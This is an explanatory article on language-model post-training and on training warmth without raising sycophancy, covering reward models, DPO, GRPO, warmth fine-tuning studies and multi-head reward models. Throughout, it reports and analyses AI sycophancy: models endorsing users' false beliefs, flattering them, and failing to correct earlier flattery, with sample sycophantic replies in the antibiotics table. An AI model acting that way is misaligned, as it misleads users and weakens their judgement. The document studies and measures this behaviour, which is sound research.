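# Training one behavioural trait without moving others: separate reward heads and contrastive data

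## How rewards shape a model's traits, and what it means to change only one

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost any passage. They then train it on far less data to answer questions, follow instructions and write in a certain manner. This later stage, called post-training, shapes much of what a user would call the model's character, such as how long its answers are, how confident and friendly they sound, and how readily it agrees with the user.

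Changing one such tendency can also change others. For example, a chat model trained to sound warmer may also agree more often with users who are wrong. Two methods are intended to make the first change without the second. One splits the reward that guides training into separately learned parts, and the other trains the model on pairs of responses that differ in only one trait. Both modify standard post-training.

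### From pretraining to a chat model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. A model's manner comes mostly from preference fine-tuning. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a supportive one give roughly the same advice (practise a little, then rest) but seem to come from two different characters.

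Developers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and adjust the network's weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The model learns by imitation, and the data contains no examples of what to avoid.

Preferences supply that. For one prompt $x$, the model writes two or more answers, and a person or another model marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. In the usual design it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers with the choices:

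$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser.

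Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so preferences determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data. The label also records only which answer won, not why.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern that later work follows. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, then had labellers rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. They used these pairs to train a scalar reward, which combined everything the labellers cared about into one number.

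Reinforcement learning then puts the reward to use. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

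The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's response distribution moves away from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far can get high scores for bad text. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### The policy that a given reward produces

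This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out along with its derivation:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the best policy, each answer's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 1 more in reward, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, 7.4 times with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times with $\beta = 0.1$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues emphasise. The starting model matters as much as the reward,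 because an answer it would almost never write stays rare unless the reward for it is very large.

In practice no one can compute the solution directly, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible answer. Trainers instead approximate it with one of several algorithms, two of which appear throughout the work on separating traits.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reads the formula backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Rafailov and colleagues insert this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels because both answers share it. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

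$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model or require the policy to generate text during training. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy's implied reward still ranks wrongly.

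Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward and the sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

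$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If every answer in a group earns nearly the same reward, the advantages carry no useful signal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the reward is high.

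*WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of a modern training recipe, and GRPO as a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) distinguishes DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, from GRPO, which keeps sampling answers from the policy as it changes. A developer who wants to change one trait can therefore choose exactly which answers DPO compares, whereas GRPO requires a reward that gives sensible scores to whatever answers the policy produces.

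### Traits, neighbours and drift

A trait is a measurable tendency in a model's responses, such as warmth, sycophancy or verbosity. The target trait is the one training is meant to change. A neighbouring trait is correlated with the target and is meant to stay the same or decrease. We measure a trait by scoring each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a function $\phi(x,y)$ (for example, its length in tokens, or 1 if it is warm and 0 if not) and averaging the scores over many prompts and answers.

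Off-target drift is the measured change in a trait that the intervention did not aim at. With $\pi$ the policy before and $\pi'$ the policy after, the drift in trait $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

Lamparth and colleagues define it for a narrower case, in which $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the best policies under a reward before and after an edit, but the same subtraction works for any change in training. The averages are taken over answers each policy generates, so a test on a fixed set of old answers cannot reveal the drift.

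Interference is a change in one trait caused by training for another. A change in the other trait is not enough to establish interference, because any further training may disturb a model a little. The natural check is to compare the model with a second one that goes through the same training without the target trait.

### Warmth and the things it resembles

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They implement this through expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, an informal register and validating language. For separating traits, it is better to define warmth more simply as friendly, caring expression towards the user, whatever the content of the answer.

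Empathy is the part of warmth that responds to a feeling. A cheerful greeting is warm but not empathetic, because the user hasn't expressed a feeling. Politeness is courtesy, and it can be completely cold, as in a well-written letter refusing a loan. Praise is a favourable judgement of the user or their work, and it may be deserved. Agreement is endorsing a claim, which is the right response when the claim is true.

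Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or praising the user more than the evidence or merit supports. Unlike the other traits, it can't be identified from wording alone. "You're right" is sycophantic if the user has just said that London is the capital of France, but accurate if the user has said Paris. Traits are easiest to confuse when the language is validating. "It makes sense that you're upset" validates a feeling without making a claim about the world, whereas "you're right about that" validates a belief. A rater or reward model that counts both as validation has mixed two traits before training begins.

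Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, also distinguish evidence from pressure. A user who explains how the body absorbs a drug supplies evidence, and a model may well change its answer in response. A user who writes that the model should agree because the user is a doctor supplies only pressure. Their first test is whether the answer stays the same when pressure is added without evidence. Their formal definition of sycophancy is broader than ordinary usage because it also includes ignoring the evidence provided, so a model that is merely stubborn would count as sycophantic.

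### One prompt and four answers

Suppose a user writes: "I've felt really low all week, and now I have a cold. I think antibiotics will cure it." The belief is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Four short answers cover the combinations of warmth and sycophancy.

| Answer | Warmth | Sycophancy | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | warm | no | "I'm so sorry, that sounds like a hard week. Antibiotics won't cure a cold, because a virus causes it." |
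| B | warm | yes | "I'm so sorry, that sounds like a hard week. You're right, antibiotics will cure your cold." |
| C | cool | no | "Antibiotics won't cure a cold, because a virus causes it." |
| D | cool | yes | "You're right, antibiotics will cure your cold." |

A and D show that an answer can have either trait without the other. A is as caring as B and as accurate as C, while D endorses the error without a kind word. Any link between warmth and sycophancy therefore comes from how often a model produces each combination, not from the language itself.

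A model might give answer D in the table because it doesn't know the correct answer. The answer counts as sycophantic only if the same model gets the question right when the user offers no opinion. The warm answers are also longer than the cool ones, so the set varies in a third trait, length.

The goal can now be exact. Let $W$ be the rate of warm answers, the combined share of A and B, and let $S$ be the rate of sycophantic answers, the combined share of B and D. Training succeeds if

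$$W(\pi') > W(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad S(\pi') \le S(\pi)$$

Moving probability from C to A meets both conditions, and so does moving it from B to A if some also moves from C. Moving it from C to B raises warmth by the same amount but fails the other condition. Every measured rate has sampling noise, so "stays level" needs a tolerance fixed in advance. The choice of prompts also matters, because there is little to be sycophantic about when the user states no belief. A test made up mainly of such prompts would show a level $S$ almost regardless of the training.

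### Where interference can arise

Traits can become linked through the preference labels. Suppose a rater sees B beside C and picks B. The rater may have liked the sympathy and missed the error, or may have shared the belief about antibiotics. Either way, the Bradley-Terry loss raises the reward of B relative to C, and the reward model may learn to reward the sympathy, the agreement or both. Mohsin and colleagues write that human preference data systematically favour agreeable responses over accurate ones that challenge the annotator's views, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. The criteria given to raters also sometimes conflict, and a single ranking has to resolve the conflict. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they gathered training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness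 first in the final evaluation.

Optimisation can cause interference even when the labels are perfect. Suppose a model gives answer A 10% of the time, B 20%, C 60% and D 10%. A and B are warm, while B and D are sycophantic, so each trait appears in 30% of answers. The model is then trained with $\beta = 0.5$ and an error-free reward of 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cool one. The formula for the optimum multiplies the shares of A and B by 7.4, leaves those of C and D unchanged, and then rescales all four to total 100%. The new shares are 25% for A, 51% for B, 21% for C and 3% for D. Warmth rises to 76% and sycophancy to 54%, although the reward did not depend on agreement.

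This happens because a reward for warmth alone scores A and B the same, so their ratio stays what it was in the starting model. On a given prompt, such a reward increases sycophancy exactly when the starting model's warm answers are sycophantic more often than its cool ones. In the example, two in three warm answers are sycophantic, compared with one in seven cool ones. GRPO has the same problem. In a group with one answer of each kind, A and B both get an advantage of +1, while D and the correct answer, C, both get −1.

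A stronger KL penalty does not fix this. With $\beta = 1$, the model in the example ends up 54% warm and 42% sycophantic, so it has moved less far along the same path. Mohsin and colleagues make the general point that the penalty constrains how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

The remaining source of unwanted change is generalisation from the training data, which requires neither a faulty label nor a reward. The same weights produce every answer, so an update that makes sympathetic openings more likely on one prompt also changes answers to prompts outside the training set. Those changes depend on associations the network already holds. People often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, and Ibrahim and colleagues propose that models learn this pattern from human-written text and that fine-tuning for warmth amplifies it. They used plain supervised fine-tuning on answers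 rewritten to be warmer but meant to keep the same content, and errors still rose. If their explanation is right, a developer could train only on answers like A and still get more answers like B on other prompts.

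## Does training for warmth bring sycophancy with it?

For their warmth experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They balanced the sample across factual, technical and creative requests, advice, refusals and other conversations. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and accuracy, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

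They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o itself. They tracked warmth with an automatic score that compares how probable a text is after words such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after words such as "The stranger said". The score rose during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

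### How much accuracy the warm models lost

The test questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MedQA (medical examination questions) and the disinformation part of MASK, an honesty benchmark. The models gave free-form answers. GPT-4o graded them, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human grades.

On plain questions, the original models got 4% to 35% of items wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The researchers then asked the same questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, described a relationship with the model or stated a false belief. The table gives the gap in error rate between the warm and original models, averaged over models and tasks.

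| User's message | Extra errors of the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher than those of the original models. The average increase for plain questions is below that range, and the averages for the hardest conditions barely reach it, so the higher figures must come from particular models and tasks. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the original ones to affirm a false belief.

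Less than half of the 12.1-point gap can be sycophancy. In the same analysis, the warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user had expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only the remaining 5.3 points depend on what the user added. The 6.8 points are a general loss of accuracy, which would matter to a developer just as much but might need a different remedy.

### What the researchers ruled out

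Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the warm models two standard tests of general ability, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Scores stayed close to those of the original models, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who relied on such benchmarks would have missed the problem.

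Answer length explains little of the gap. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the average effect on plain questions from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on a cold version of the data, in which GPT-4o's answers were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. The researchers used the same training settings for both versions with the two open models, but GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold data, which makes its comparison weaker.

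The researchers also put the warmth instructions in a system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. This caused similar losses in some cases, but the losses were smaller on average and less consistent across models and tasks. When the question contained a false belief, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

### Fine-tuning on the same conversations without warmth

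The cold answers are also rewritten, so isolating ShareGPT's effect on a model requires training on the original conversations. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They hypothesised that distribution shift was responsible, meaning that training on long, casual conversations makes a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the conversations.

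They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and prepared three versions. One kept the original answers. Another used Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions throughout. An "adaptive" version varied the tone by subject: direct for facts and mathematics, firm for users' mistakes, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for personal troubles. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows the change from the untuned model in percentage points, with results for the original answers before the slash and for the warm answers after it.

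| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| GSM8K | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |

The model trained on warm answers did better than the one trained on the original answers in nine of the fifteen comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. The warm training did make the models more empathetic. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, Llama rose from 3.47 to 4.28 with warm answers and fell to 3.25 with the original ones. For these small models and these tests, fine-tuning on ShareGPT accounts for most of the damage.

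The experiment is much less informative about sycophancy. Shi and colleagues measured it with 900 multiple-choice questions about philosophy, language research and politics, in which the user states an opinion before asking. They counted how often the model chose an answer that differed from the user's opinion. The untuned Llama did so 3.7% of the time, Qwen 6.4% and DeepSeek 4.3%. The models already agreed with the user on at least 93% of questions, so they had little room to become more sycophantic. After training, the counts for the warm and unrewritten versions differed by at most eight questions out of 900. Many of the questions also have no agreed answer, so the test measures how often a model repeats the user's opinion, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often it endorses false claims.

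The format of the other tests also matters, because TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple choice here, which leaves a model little opportunity to soften a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues found losses in free-text answers but almost none on MMLU, which is also multiple choice. On TriviaQA, where the models wrote out their answers, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more than the unrewritten ones. That difference may overstate the harm, because the scoring required a match with the reference answer, which a chatty paraphrase can fail.

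### Evidence for a warmth effect in the same experiments

Shi and colleagues also compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt does not change a model's weights, so any loss it causes cannot come from fine-tuning. With the warmth instructions of Ibrahim and colleagues, Llama fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 55% to 43% on MedQA and from 50% to 38% on MASK. GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points on TriviaQA, but its honesty score rose from 12% to 44%. Llama's mathematics score also rose, from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped it organise its reasoning.

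Another prompt put accuracy before warmth, instructing the model to be supportive where appropriate but never to agree with a wrong claim. Llama's empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.78, its honesty score from 50% to 85%, and its rate of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 22.8%. GPT-4o-mini also improved on all three measures, with a larger gain than Llama's in honesty, from 12% to 66%, and smaller gains in the other two. A model can therefore become somewhat warmer and less sycophantic at the same time, although both models still sided with the user on more than three quarters of the questions.

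To reduce distribution shift in the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of datasets similar to their tests. They made warm and adaptive versions but no neutral one. Warm training on this set left most factual scores nearly unchanged, with TruthfulQA moving by at most 2 points. This supports their view that a mismatch between the ShareGPT conversations and the tests caused much of the earlier damage.

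Honesty was the exception. After warm training on the matched data, the MASK score fell from 50% to 27% on Llama, from 31% to 22% on Qwen and from 68% to 55% on DeepSeek. MASK has only 125 items, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The fall on Qwen could be noise, but the fall on Llama is too large for that. Without a neutral version, we cannot tell the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning itself. The adaptive version offers a partial comparison because it used the same questions. Warm training gave lower honesty scores than adaptive training on all three models, on both the matched and the ShareGPT data. A change in the corpus cannot explain this difference, but the firm answers in the adaptive data might, since they may have taught the models to correct people.

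Sycophancy hardly fell, even though about 15% of the matched training examples dealt with users' mistakes or sycophancy itself. Adaptive training raised Llama's non-sycophantic rate from 0.037 to 0.096, the best result of any fine-tuned model in the study. Warm training left it at 0.037.

The two groups also disagree about emotion. When Shi and colleagues added sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to factual questions, their warm models' scores did not consistently drop more than those of the untuned models. On TriviaQA, the warm Llama lost 5 points and the untuned one 4, while the warm DeepSeek lost 1 and the untuned one 4. But these warm models were trained on the matched data, and the added sentences contained no false beliefs.

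### An experiment that would decide between them

The cold control partly addresses the objection that distribution shift caused the damage. The cold models were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones, so if the conversations alone had caused the damage, the cold models should have deteriorated too. But training on concise, direct answers may help models answer factual questions. That improvement could have offset a loss from the conversations, in which case the gap between the warm and cold models would overstate the harm from warmth.

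Differences in model size and training intensity may explain some of the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and in their tests only the smallest model lost general ability. They trained for about 200 weight updates (two passes over 1,617 conversations in batches of 16). Shi and colleagues used only small models and trained them harder, with about 500 updates (one pass over 15,870 conversations in batches of 32) at twice the learning rate. General forgetting could easily hide an effect of warmth under those conditions.

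A decisive experiment would train the same models, with the same settings, on four versions of one set of conversations: the original answers, a neutral paraphrase, a warm rewrite and a cold rewrite. The paraphrase is necessary because any rewriting by GPT-4o may change the content as well as the tone. Researchers should also check every warm rewrite for weakened corrections, because a check of 50 could miss a small but systematic shift. All four versions should have similar lengths, and several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance.

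Each trained model would then answer the same factual questions in free text, with and without a false belief and with and without an expression of sadness. If the false belief raises the error rate more in the warm model than in the paraphrase model, warmth training increases sycophancy. If the two increases are equal but both models make more errors than the untuned one, Shi and colleagues are right about the cause. If the warm model makes more errors than the paraphrase model by the same amount with and without the belief, warmth reduces accuracy without increasing sycophancy. Neither group has published this comparison.

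### A developer's account of the trade-off

Anthropic described a similar tension in a December 2025 post on user wellbeing. It gave its newest models conversations in which older Claude models may have been sycophantic and asked them to continue from the middle. This is a hard test because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5.

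Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between making a model warm and keeping it from being sycophantic. Its training of Haiku 4.5 emphasised pushback, which sometimes felt excessive to users in testing. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks that is probably why the model scored lower. The account is useful because Anthropic, unlike outsiders, knows what it changed in training. Still, the three models differ in size and in other ways, and the post includes no measurement of their warmth. Pushback that feels excessive may also come from poor judgement about when to disagree, which could affect warm and cold models equally.

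On a different test, which used simulated conversations that began afresh, all three models, including Opus 4.5, scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. A model that rarely starts flattering a user can therefore still fail to stop once flattery is under way. The comparison shows that a developer faced the tension in practice and had to choose a balance, but not that warmth caused the low score.

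### Whether the network represents the traits separately

Ibrahim and colleagues used no reward and no new preference labels, so any link between warmth and sycophancy in their results must have come from the rewritten answers or from associations that the models already held.

A network may use the same internal features for several ways of pleasing a user. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested this for three behaviours: agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise of the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim. For each behaviour, they found a direction in the space of the network's internal activations by taking the average over responses that showed the behaviour and subtracting the average over responses that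 did not.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement almost coincide, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 they are nearly perpendicular, at 0.07, although they move somewhat closer again in the last layers. So the network represents the two kinds of agreement differently even when the answers look alike. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

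The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations as it generated text. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for false agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of its effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the rate of one of the agreement behaviours by 7.9. On harder questions from TruthfulQA, steering false agreement still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the next most affected one.

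These results are evidence against sycophancy being a single internal mechanism, but Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test warmth or emotional validation; the closest thing they measured was praise. Training can also still change several traits at once, even if each has a separate direction. The researchers found their directions by varying praise and correctness independently, which ordinary training data does not do. They explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with every trait in the mixture, and that this is how earlier methods, including persona vectors, could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. Fine-tuning probably works similarly. If the warm examples also agree with users more often than the cool ones, training can make the model both warmer and more likely to agree.

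### Raters and users who prefer agreement

Preference training can add a link of its own. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive exactly when optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $a(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. For the best policy under a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the change in the rate of sycophantic answers is

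$$S(\pi^{*}) - S(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(a(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\beta}$ in the starting model. In the earlier antibiotics example, with a reward for warmth alone and $\beta = 0.5$, the covariance is 0.70 and the denominator is 2.92. Their ratio, 0.24, is the rise in sycophancy from 30% to 54%.

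When the KL penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. In the example, agreeing answers average 0.67 and correcting ones 0.14, because more of the agreeing answers are warm. Under a weaker penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction. The effect is smaller if the starting model almost never endorses the false belief, because optimisation then has few agreeing answers to amplify.

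A learned reward can get a preference for agreement only from labelled pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, so winning most comparisons is not enough. Suppose the agreeing answer wins with a probability of 60% in nine comparisons and 1% in a tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.09, and the learned reward favours correction on average. A few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject a false answer can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

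Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with a false belief attached and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the output more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The researchers did not collect data on the raters behind these reward models, and their account of why raters would favour agreement is partly conjecture.

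In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. The 2025 preprint describes two experiments with 1,604 people, who read a model's response to someone else's dispute or discussed a conflict of their own with a model. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

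People apparently value the endorsement itself, rather than a friendly tone. In the experiment with written disputes, the researchers also varied whether the response sounded human or machine-like, and they report that the effects held across these differences in style. Paid raters may have a weaker preference for agreement, because they usually judge answers to other people's questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers. This would apply to feedback that a company collects from its own users.

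Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction for cases where a trainer can detect agreement with a false belief. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every such answer can hold sycophancy at its starting level. In the antibiotics example, the smallest amount that does so is 0.51. Sycophancy then stays at 30%, while warmth still rises from 30% to 67%, compared with 76% without the correction. They did not test this minimal correction in training, and they warn that optimisation may exploit the errors of any real detector. The method depends on scoring agreement separately from the rest of the reward.

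## Separate reward heads: one score for each trait

With reward heads, one model can produce several scores using little extra compute, including the score for agreement that Shapira and colleagues' correction requires.

### One network, several scores

To score an answer, a reward model runs the prompt and the answer through a language model and takes the internal state at the end of the text. This state is a vector $h(x,y)$, with 4,096 entries in a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. An ordinary reward model multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products to get one number. A model with several heads repeats this last step with different weights for each trait $j$:

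$$r_j(x,y) = w_j^{\top} h(x,y) + b_j$$

Each head adds 4,097 parameters to the model, so nineteen heads enlarge it by about 0.001%. But all the heads take the same vector as input, so a head can measure a trait only if the shared network encodes information about that trait in the vector.

In the antibiotics example, an accurate warmth head gives 1 to the warm answers A and B and 0 to the others, while an accurate sycophancy head gives 1 to B and D and 0 to the others. Suppose the reward is the warmth score minus the sycophancy score. With the same starting shares as before and $\beta = 0.5$, the share of warm answers rises from 30% to 60% and the share of sycophantic answers falls from 30% to 14%. Rewarding warmth alone raised them to 76% and 54%. The equal weights are arbitrary, and choosing them is a separate problem.

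A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each trait. Each model then learns its own features, but the developer has to store and run all of these large models.

A language model can also act as a judge and score a list of criteria without any training. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 this way for evaluation, prompting it to mark an answer true or false for sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary verbosity. Changing the definition of sycophancy only requires rewriting one sentence of the prompt, whereas a reward head would need new labels. But the judge has to generate text for every answer it scores.

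An ensemble of reward models also gives each answer several scores, but every member estimates the same quantity, so there is no separate score for warmth. Averaging the scores cancels errors that the members make independently, but not errors they share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Heads trained on human ratings

The most direct way to train a head is on human ratings of its trait. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected such ratings for *HelpSteer* because a model trained on preferences alone can learn to favour an unhelpful answer just because it is long. Their dataset of 37,000 samples has ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness.

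The group took more care over the ratings in its next dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each answer on a scale from 0 to 4, kept the three raters who agreed best, and excluded about half of all annotations. This left 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. They added five heads to Llama 3 70B and trained the model to minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \big(r_j(x,y) - s_j\big)^2$$

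where $s_j$ is the human rating of the answer for attribute $j$. A rating belongs to a single answer, so these scores are comparable between prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards.

The model ranked 88.8% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. A version with 340 billion parameters reached 92.0%, the best result at the time. But Llama 3 70B scored only 66.1% after the group trained it on the older HelpSteer ratings, compared with 79.1% and 73.9% after training on two ordinary preference datasets. Both HelpSteer datasets cover the same five attributes, so separate ratings don't guarantee a good reward model. The newer dataset had answers from stronger and more varied models, and more raters for each answer.

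*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which has 19 heads. Its developers took an 8-billion-parameter reward model that already predicted preferences, froze the network, and fitted the new heads by ordinary linear regression, which runs on a CPU. A small additional network uses the prompt to set each head's weight in the final score. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored close to the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model.

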